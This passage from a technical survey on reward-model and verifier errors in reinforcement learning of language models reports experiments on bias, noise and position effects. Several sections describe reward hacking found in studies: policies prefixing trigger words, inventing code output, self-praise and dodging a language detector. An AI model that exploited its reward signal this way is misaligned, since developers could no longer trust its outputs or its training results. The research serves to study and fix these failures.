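In the terms used earlier for scalar reward models, the favoured style has a feature offset. Bias cannot reverse learning when the criterion is equally strict or lenient towards every response, but it can when the bias favours a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

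### Experiments with systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. It calls an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or on other properties of the response. Training used a checker with deliberate errors, and an exact checker measured how well the policies performed. The table shows the share of correct answers to new problems after 500 training steps.

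| Errors in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
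| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, as the theory predicts, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when half of its correct answers were marked as failing. Systematic misses did almost no damage here because the policies learned to avoid the format that caused them.

Systematic false alarms were much worse. When near misses passed, the false-alarm rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. With "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct reasoning and put the word in front of it. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output.

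The two words had such different effects because they belonged to different habits. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage" of a trigger, meaning the average advantage that responses containing it would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that these responses are correct more often than others. The researchers trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one for each run. Four of them show the pattern:

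| Phrase that always passes | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct reasoning spread along with it, and the policy stopped improving too early. A common phrase associated with bad responses destroyed performance. When the phrase was "reason step by", the policy kept repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer phrase of this kind did little harm, presumably because better responses displaced it before it could spread.

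The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, one verifier passed near misses on both sides of the correct value, and another passed them on only one side. The second made fewer errors at the start and therefore had a higher J, but it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. The one-sided errors probably trained the policy to give answers that were too high or too low.

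A low J at the start does not always prevent learning either. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English, so J began close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers less reliable. When "python" responses passed 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy ignored the trigger and learned almost normally. This fits the selection model, in which a habit keeps spreading only while it passes more often than the alternative. Honest attempts succeeded about 20% of the time at the start, so even responses with the 50% trigger initially passed more often. The policy's arithmetic apparently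 improved enough to remove this advantage before the habit became common.

The pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the errors were artificial, and all the experiments used one simple task with a word or pattern that the researchers chose.

### Errors in real verifiers

Real errors can be systematic without causing a collapse. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, pass some wrong programs every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems with these tests, and another copy with about a hundred different tests per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

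The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems scored with the larger set of tests, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points (90% range −0.42 to +0.74). The share of rewards that went to false positives did not grow during training, and two other model families gave similar results.

Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and confirmed that 48% were actually wrong programs. The others included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. In 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only those programs.

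The effect was probably small because the policy had no general exploit to learn. Exploiting a weak test for one problem does not help with another, and on the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and training selected some of these mistakes but did not create a general tendency. The study used small models and short runs, and both versions improved by less than three points on new MBPP problems, so there was little improvement for the errors to reduce.

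Language-model judges are more vulnerable, because one phrase may earn a pass on every prompt. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge tended to pass responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, and most of the false positives were empty responses. Gupta and Joshi report that there is not yet a theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' for errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

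Plesner and colleagues saw a milder decline when language models judged whether programs would pass their tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score reached 0.871. Both judges passed more than 90% of the correct results, so strictness was not the problem. The smaller judge's passes were less often correct. But each judge had only one run and assessed a different policy's programs, so the comparison does not show whether the decline came from poorer discrimination or from a bias that the policy exploited.

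## What does each error do when the reward is a score or a pairwise verdict?

A score can be too high or too low by any amount, and training uses the differences between scores, so which errors matter depends on which scores the algorithm compares and how far apart they are. If the reward comes from a pairwise judge, the order in which the judge receives the responses also matters.

### Offsets in GRPO

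Suppose a scalar reward model gives response i the score

rᵢ = qᵢ + c + βfᵢ

Here qᵢ reflects quality, c is an offset shared by every response to the prompt, and fᵢ is 1 if the response has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ, which gives:

Aᵢ = [(qᵢ − q̄) + β(fᵢ − f̄)] / σ

The shared offset c cancels out, but the bonus β remains. Of two equally good responses in a group, the one with the feature gets an advantage β/σ higher, so training makes the feature more common. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, prove the same result for length terms that developers deliberately add to the reward. Such a term affects the advantage even when the rest of the reward gives the responses equal scores.

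A small offset has the most effect when the responses in a group are otherwise equally good. If four of eight such responses have the feature and receive a bonus β, the group's standard deviation σ is β/2, and the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the bonus is 0.01 or 10. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this when a reward combines correctness with a preference for short answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, length alone determines the advantages, and training reinforces a wrong answer for being short.

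A policy that never produces the feature can't learn it from the reward.

A KL penalty limits how far the feature spreads. If training maximises the average score minus λ times the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. The shared offset cancels in the rescaling, but the bonus multiplies the odds of a feature unrelated to quality by e^(β/λ). With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, a feature that started in 1% of responses would end up in 60%. GRPO's division by σ changes the exact figure.

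### Algorithms without a group average

The simplest policy-gradient method raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, without subtracting a baseline. Even then, a prompt offset doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to 1, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average.

The offset does add noise, because each update uses only a few responses. Suppose good responses to a prompt score 11 and bad ones 9. Training then raises the probability of whichever response it samples, and does so only slightly more for good ones. The average squared reward, which determines the size of the noise, is 101. It would be 1 if the algorithm first subtracted 10, so with the offset, training needs about a hundred times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting the average of a batch with many different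 prompts removes a constant offset, but not differences in offset between prompts.

Another common algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, called a value model, to predict the reward, and subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. This removes prompt offsets only as far as the value model can predict them. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, argue that PPO becomes unstable when score levels differ between prompts. They replaced the score with the probability that a response beats a reference response to the same prompt.

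One of their experiments is relevant to prompt offsets. A weak reference raises the reward of every response to its prompt, and a value model without access to the reference cannot predict this increase. When the value model had access, the trained policy scored higher on five of six skills, with 36.4 rather than 34.0 on maths, for example. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because the value model without it also learned from an approximation of the reward.

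Offsets can also do harm if developers transform the scores before subtracting anything. A sigmoid function, which squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, turns scores of 1 and −1 into 0.73 and 0.27. A prompt offset of 5 changes those results to 0.998 and 0.982, and an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation would barely distinguish the two responses. Li and colleagues avoided this by subtracting a reference response's score before applying the sigmoid.

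### Training on a natural length preference

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on prompts from a chatbot comparison website, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. In a second version, they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group. The table shows benchmark scores and average response lengths in tokens.

| | Arena-Hard score | Length | AlpacaEval score | Length |
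|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GRPO with length factor | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| **Qwen3-8B** before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled response length. The extra length was apparently unnecessary, because the policies trained with the length factor scored as well or better with much shorter responses.

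A length offset in the reward model is a likely cause, but GRPO can also lengthen responses by itself. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that the original algorithm divides each response's contribution to the loss by its length. A bad response therefore gets a smaller penalty per token if it is long. The length factor would counteract both causes, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

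### Training on a known bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ambiguity by adding their own offset. A judge based on Qwen3.5-27B scored responses against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. This bonus was large, since they counted any score above 0.5 as success on the task. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, with bonuses for particular words, a certain format, blessing phrases or self-praise.

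The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, which the table shows. The exceptions were blessing phrases in instruction following and the special format in health answers, probably because the policy almost never produced them. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. Above 1, it was more common in successful ones. The last two columns show scores on a related benchmark, where the untrained model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health.

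| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step | Score with bonus | Score without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health: blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
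| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

Within each task, features that often accompanied good responses spread earlier. Training reinforced them together with the good responses, as it did with the trigger phrases in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Self-praise spread last but did the most damage on both tasks. A feature that accompanies poor responses may take longer to spread, and the model may learn more of those responses' faults along with it, but six runs are too few to establish this.

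The damage did not appear in every evaluation. On Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise from instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for the habits the policy had learned.

The special format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The researchers attribute the similar speeds to the difficulty of producing the format, which Qwen3-4B managed in only 66% of attempts even when asked directly. GRPO's division by σ probably also contributes, because a larger bonus increases σ. For example, if quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 and a quarter of responses had the feature, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 would raise β/σ only from 1.26 to 2.10.

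### Accurate scores that are too close together

A policy can learn slowly from a reward model even if the model ranks every response correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies "reward variance", the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, the policy gets almost no indication of which response is better.

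"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The paper also proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher score than all the others, which it may rank in any order.

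To test this, the researchers needed a true reward they could measure, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM. They trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the policy, Pythia-2.8B, instead of from an existing dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but moved the scores closer together. All scores were on a common scale.

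| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on each reward with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Training on the compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the true reward.

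After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations come partly from including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues note that they may not appear with other reward models.

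Compressing a reward model's scores doesn't change its pair accuracy or AUC, because both depend only on the order of the scores. It doesn't change d′ either, because d′ measures distance in units of the scores' own standard deviation. Spread is therefore a third property of a reward model, besides discrimination and response bias.

The selection model from the previous section shows how spread and discrimination combine. With scores in place of pass rates, it gives:

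rate of improvement in quality = correlation between score and quality × spread of scores × spread of quality

"Spread" here means the standard deviation among one prompt's responses. The correlation reflects discrimination within the prompt, including any loss from feature offsets.

The formula is only a rough guide. If we assume bell curves and apply it to the table, it predicts the fastest progress for the true reward, but that did not happen in the first epochs.

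High variance isn't good in itself, since offsets and noise also spread the scores. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models on several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. The best reward model differed between policies, partly because variance depends on which responses a policy tends to write.

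Accuracy matters more in long training runs. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so spread doesn't matter there.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, while RLOO subtracts the mean of the other responses' scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the two results are equal apart from a constant factor. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the spread of scores from the formula above. If a reward model's scores for a prompt were all ten times closer together, GRPO would calculate practically the same advantages.

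GRPO should therefore largely remove the disadvantage of Razin and colleagues' compressed reward model, at least where the compression is even. They state that their conclusions also apply to GRPO, which they used in a further comparison of public reward models. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spread, because the models also differ in accuracy.

The division also enlarges noise. Suppose the reward model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on each of two prompts, and response quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.1 on the second. Noise then makes up 8% of the variance in scores on the first prompt and 90% on the second. Without the division, the second prompt would have little influence on training. GRPO scales the scores on both prompts to the same variance, so the second prompt counts as much as the first, although its advantages are mostly noise.

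*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In an experiment with a Bradley–Terry reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and diversity of responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates. This limit doubles when the variance of a prompt's rewards halves.

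Low spread thus slows learning in RLOO, while in GRPO it makes learning noisier unless the noise shrinks along with the differences in quality. A small feature offset behaves like the noise in this example, except that it pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt.

### Three ways to order a pair

A pairwise judge gives verdicts instead of scores, so developers have to convert the verdicts into rewards. They can compare the responses in a group with each other and reward each one by its share of wins, or compare every response with a reference. The effect of position bias depends on how they order the two responses in each comparison.

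If the order is random, each response gets the bonus for the favoured slot half the time. No response benefits on average, but the bias becomes noise because the bonus decides some comparisons that quality would otherwise have decided.

If the order follows the sampling order, the response sampled first always takes the first slot and gets a bonus unrelated to its content. A policy cannot learn to write its responses earlier, so this too acts as noise over many updates, although the same positions benefit in every group.

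If a reference response always takes the second slot, every response from the policy gets the same bonus. This resembles a prompt offset, but it doesn't cancel out, because no verdict is better than a win. With judge B's position bias of b = 1.25, a response exactly as good as the reference wins 81% of the time, which leaves little room for a slightly better one to win more often. In the two-alternative model, a small difference in quality changes the average reward only e^(−b²/4), or 0.68, times as much as it would with an unbiased judge.

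GRPO makes up for part of this loss by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When most verdicts are wins, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.39, so dividing by it raises the signal to 0.87 of its unbiased size in very large groups. In groups of eight, the figure is 0.78, because 19% of the groups contain only wins and add nothing to the gradient.

A random order also reduces the signal to 0.68, but the standard deviation stays at 0.50, so dividing by it restores none of the lost signal. For small differences in quality, a fixed slot is therefore better than a random order if the judge sees each response only once. If the judge compares the responses in both orders and the noise in its two verdicts is independent, averaging them gives 0.87 of the signal from an unbiased judge that gives the same number of verdicts.

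These are calculations, not measurements, and they assume the reference is about as good as the policy's responses. A bonus of b for the policy's slot has the same effect as making the reference worse by b. If the reference is much better than the responses, the bonus can even help by turning near-certain losses into close comparisons.

### Comparing with a reference response

Xu, Zuo and colleagues compared each response with a reference, showing the reward model the pair in both orders. The model returned the probability that the response was better than the reference, and they averaged the two probabilities, so a response identical to the reference got exactly 0.5. They also trained the reward model on every pair in both orders, with a small penalty for judgments that changed with the order.

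Even with averaging, the reward saturates when a response is much better or worse than the reference. The researchers consider this an advantage because the policy gains little additional reward on prompts where it already beats the reference, which weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model there. This works in PPO, but GRPO would enlarge the remaining differences again because it divides by their standard deviation.

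A 70-billion-parameter model averaged 52.3 on internal tests with this method and 50.9 with ordinary PPO. Its scores rose on six of eight public benchmarks and fell on the other two. The comparison changed both the reward model and the form of the reward, so it doesn't show how much the reference contributed.

The quality of the reference also mattered. With a smaller model, the researchers generated several responses to each prompt and used a scalar reward model to choose the reference.

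| Reference | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| A single response | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

A better reference helped, but results dropped when it was chosen from more than 30 responses. The researchers attribute the drop to the scalar reward model, which became less reliable at choosing among so many. More surprisingly, the worst of five responses was a better reference than a single response. They attribute this to single responses varying more in quality from prompt to prompt, so that the same reward means different things on different prompts. The differences in results are fairly small, and chance may explain some of them.

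A fixed reference also becomes easier to beat as the policy improves. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their Rubric-ARM reinforcement learning experiments by using the current policy's own response to each prompt as the reference, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares this reference with other responses from the policy in both orders, and each of those responses gets a reward of 1, ½ or 0 for two, one or no wins. The reference improves with the policy, so the typical comparison stays close.

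### One order or both in training

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, tested the effect of order with a model that generates images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO in groups of eight images, and Qwen3-VL-8B judged which image in a pair fitted the prompt better. They turned the judge's answers into rewards in several ways, including these three:

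- The judge sees each of the 28 pairs once, with the earlier image first, and each image's reward is its share of wins.
- The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as a tie.
- The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the image with the higher total log-odds wins.

This judge has a strong position bias. On a separate test with human labels, it was right in 86.6% of pairs when the better image came first and in 45.1% when it came second. The formulas for pairwise judges give a d′ of 0.70 and a b of 0.87, and predict 69% accuracy without the bias. Adding the log-odds from both orders gave 70.1% accuracy, close to the prediction.

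When training compared each pair in only one order, the image in the first slot won 62.5% of the comparisons. The first image in a group was always in the first slot and had a mean reward of 0.625, while the last image was always in the second slot and had a mean of 0.376. A constant bias toward the first slot would produce this pattern, with the mean reward falling by about 0.036 from each image to the next.

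The researchers measured success by how often HPSv2.1, a separate model trained on human preferences, scored the trained generator's image higher than the original generator's. They also used each method to pick the best of eight images, without any training.

| | One order | Both orders, votes | Both orders, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls per group | 28 | 56 | 56 |
| Win rate after 200 steps | 62.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
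| Win rate after 600 steps | 68.1% | 69.9% | 74.3% |
| Best of eight: share of the possible improvement | 47.7% | 56.1% | 64.2% |

After 200 steps, training with one order was an average of 3.84 points behind training with log-odds from both orders across 16 runs, with a 95% range of 0.2 to 7.5. People also preferred images from the log-odds version, choosing them in 54.6% of comparisons.

Chang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that position bias caused the gap. The log-odds version also used twice as many judge calls and combined the answers differently. Computing time alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the one-order version was still behind after training for as many GPU-hours.

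The middle column suggests that how the answers were combined mattered most. Voting in both orders also removes the bonus for early images, but after 200 steps it was only 0.6 points better than using one order, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a strong position bias, the two verdicts often conflict (in 45% of pairs on another set of images), and voting then ignores which image the judge preferred more strongly. Adding the log-odds removes the bias before the judge's preference becomes a verdict, so those pairs still have a winner.

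The bonus for early images was also fairly small. If the eight rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the bonus would account for about 6% of their variance.

In best-of-eight selection, the gap between one order and log-odds was 16.4 points, or 15.0 without an extra rule that the researchers used for selection but not for training. They suggest that the bias only adds noise to training but leads directly to picking early images in selection. This may be right, but 16.4 and 3.84 are on different scales.

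A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Measured from that baseline, the one-order version improved about 23% less than the log-odds version after 200 training steps, and about 26% less in selection. Three runs with random rewards averaged a win rate of only 42%, and measured from 42%, the shortfall in training was 16%. The evidence that position bias does less harm in training than in selection is therefore weak.

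## Which repair suits which error?

Position bias, a misplaced criterion, a feature offset and poor discrimination are different errors, and a repair for one usually does little for the other three. Some repairs raise a benchmark score without making individual verdicts more accurate.

### Position bias: using both orders

If a judge returns probabilities, developers can remove a constant position bias exactly by adding the log-odds in favour of a response from both orders. With a preference q and a slot effect s, the log-odds are q + s when the response comes first and q − s when it comes second. The sum is 2q, so the slot effect cancels.

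For judge B, which strongly favours the first slot, this would raise average accuracy from 70% to 78% if the noise is the same in both calls. If the noise is independent, summing also cancels some of it, and accuracy would reach 86%.

Adding up verdicts works less well. Suppose a developer accepts a verdict when both orders agree and picks at random when they conflict. With independent noise, judge B's two verdicts agree on 45.5% of pairs and are right on 94% of those, but the random picks bring overall accuracy back to exactly 70%. The developer can use votes to identify reliable pairs, but not to recover the judge's preference on the others. This fits the image-generation experiment by Chang and colleagues, where training on summed log-odds beat training on votes.

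Randomising the order needs no extra calls, but it only turns the bias into noise, so judge B stays at 70%. With many candidates, a ring works better. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) places the candidates in a random circle and compares each one with the next. Every candidate then appears once in each slot, so a constant slot effect cancels in its total log-odds.

### Estimating the bias first and aligning second

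*DIAL* estimates each judge's slot effect from many comparisons, then aligns the corrected preferences with human ones. Because it ranks language models rather than single responses, it can estimate the slot effect even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares model A with B, B with C, and C with A, each time with the first-named model first. When we add the three log-odds, the differences in quality cancel, leaving three times the slot effect.

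The second stage combines the judges' corrected scores into a consensus and fits it to a limited number of human comparisons. In the "anchored" version, the human data only rescale the consensus. In the "adaptive" version, they can also change its ranking.

In a simulation that followed the method's own assumptions, with ten models, four judges and at most 200 human comparisons, the anchored ranking had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking, compared with 0.75 for the human comparisons alone. In another simulation, with 800 human comparisons, the researchers let the slot effect vary from pair to pair. The anchored ranking's correlation fell from 0.978 to 0.932, still above the 0.894 from human comparisons alone.

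The researchers also collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. They took the five judges most sensitive to response order and kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons. Rankings that ignored order got markedly worse, while those from *DIAL* stayed stable, even with eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time.

Removing position bias did not make the judges agree with people on every type of prompt. On non-English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus as a match for human preferences in every usable split of the data, but it never rejected a consensus refitted to those prompts.

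### Training a judge to be consistent

Developers can also train the judge itself to ignore order. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with EIS-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. For each training pair, the judge writes 16 judgments in each order and earns a reward for correct verdicts. Each judgment's advantage is the sum of two parts, one relative to all 32 judgments and one relative to the 16 in the same order. The first part is meant to teach the judge that the two orders are equivalent. Used alone, the first part did not improve performance on JudgeBench.

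The researchers count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. This measure rewards consistency as well as accuracy. Judge A, which is right 70% of the time in either order, scores only 49% if its noise is independent. If it repeated its first verdict after every swap, it would score 70% without being right any more often. We can separate accuracy from consistency by calculating the average accuracy of single verdicts, which is the share of pairs right in both orders plus half the share of inconsistent pairs. The last two columns of the JudgeBench table are calculated from the first two.

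| Training | Right in both orders | Same response in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| GRPO, balanced order | 52.0% | 73.4% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, every pair in both orders, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 26.0% | 62.9% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 24.3% | 66.3% |

EIS-GRPO raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7.7 points, but raised average accuracy by only 1.6 points. The judge also became more consistent in its mistakes. On ReasoningJudgeBench, a larger test from the same researchers, average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 54.8%, while the share of pairs judged wrongly in both orders rose from 30.9% to 35.5%.

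Without separate accuracies for the two orders, H and F are unknown, but the inconsistency rate limits how large the bias can be. The original judge's d′ was 0.53 if it had no average bias and 0.59 if all its inconsistent verdicts favoured the same slot. Under the same two assumptions, the trained judge's d′ was 0.59 and 0.62, so discrimination improved slightly at best. Removing the largest possible constant bias from the original judge would have raised its average accuracy to 66.1%, which is nearly the whole gain from training.

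The training had a cost elsewhere. On a test of helpfulness and safety, the judge's score fell from 83.3 to 77.8.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for consistency. A verdict earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if not, plus another +1 or −1 depending on whether it agrees with a verdict from the other order. Two correct verdicts therefore earn an average of 2, two wrong verdicts earn 0, and one of each earns −1. A judge that cannot find the right answer earns more by being wrong in both orders than by being wrong in only one.

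Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average accuracy of 59.6% on MT-Bench and picked the same response in both orders for only 25.2% of pairs. By the calculation used for EIS-GRPO, removing its position bias could have raised accuracy to about 71%, if the bias was similar on every pair. Ordinary GRPO on chatbot preferences raised it to 75.7%, and the full method to 77.6%, so the judge's discrimination must have improved too. Most of the gain came from training on correct answers. Adding only the consistency reward to GRPO raised consistency by 0.4 to 2.5 points on four judge benchmarks and changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.4 points.

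A judge can also be trained on the agreement among its own verdicts. In *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the judge assesses each pair eight times, and training treats a combination of these verdicts and earlier ones as the correct answer. Explanations that resemble the others earn a small bonus. For Qwen3-4B, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 69.7% to 74.2% on RewardBench and from 50.0% to 56.1% on JudgeBench. Liang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in consistency, but the measure also depends on accuracy.

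Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench rose less, from 78.6% to 80.3%. If those figures are typical of both orders, the share of inconsistent pairs fell from about 18% to 12%, and the share wrong in both orders rose from 12.5% to 13.6%. The reward doesn't compare the two orders, so a judge that always picked the first slot would agree with itself perfectly and receive the maximum reward. This makes the method risky for a judge with a strong position bias.

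### A criterion that is too strict or too lenient

If a verifier discriminates well but passes too much or too little, developers can move its threshold. When the two kinds of error differ in cost, the earlier formula for the best criterion becomes:

c = ln[(share wrong × cost of a false alarm) / (share correct × cost of a miss)] / d′

The table applies this to a verifier with the d′ of 1.535 used in earlier examples, judging 100 responses, half of them correct. The less serious error has a penalty of 1 and the more serious error has a penalty of 4.

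| Criterion c | H | F | Total cost if false alarms cost more | Total cost if misses cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 113 | 37 |
| −0.51 (lenient verifier) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 85 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 55 | 55 |
| +0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 37 | 113 |

The lenient verifier is almost ideal if misses are four times as harmful as false alarms, but a very poor choice if the reverse is true. In reinforcement learning, false alarms are usually more harmful because a policy can learn to exploit them.

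To set the threshold, developers need labelled responses from the policy they are training, so that they can choose the value that gives the intended false-alarm rate. With 200 wrong responses, an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a very low target needs far more labels. If a language-model verifier returns only verdicts, developers can threshold the probability of "pass", or ask several times and require a minimum number of passes. If the verifier is a program that compares strings, they can only change its rules.

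### Feature offsets need an outside standard

A swap test works for position bias, but developers can't swap the lengths of two responses without changing the responses. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's own comparisons can't identify a bias tied to the items it compares. Suppose a judge scores long responses 0.8 higher on average. The long responses may be 0.8 better, or they may be equally good and receive a 0.8 bonus for length, or the explanation may be anything in between. These explanations all fit the judge's comparisons equally well, so a correction based on those comparisons alone reflects the developer's prior assumption about the bias.

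An outside standard separates bias from a real difference in quality. It can be human labels, pairs that differ only in the feature, or independent ratings such as the Chatbot Arena votes that CHARM uses. If a reward model scores long responses 0.8 higher and people judge them to be 0.3 better on the same scale, the offset is 0.5. Subtracting the full 0.8 would create a new bias of 0.3 against long responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski saw similar harm when they subtracted prompt averages that partly reflected quality.

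The standard must also cover the cases where developers will apply the correction. An alignment that suits most of the data can fail on part of it, as with the non-English prompts in *DIAL*.

### Poor discrimination: recovering lost information

Swapping and threshold changes can't help a judge that has no information about quality. If its preference q averages zero whichever response is better, so does the 2q that remains after swapping, and the judge still chooses at random. Moving a threshold doesn't change the ROC curve.

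However, a judge sometimes has more information than its verdicts show. Kwok and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare records of AI agents' attempts at command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The model scored both attempts in the same prompt. The researchers averaged all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable score. They then tested three refinements separately.

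| Refinement | Accuracy on pairs without it | Accuracy on pairs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores (20 levels) | 73.1% | 77.5% |
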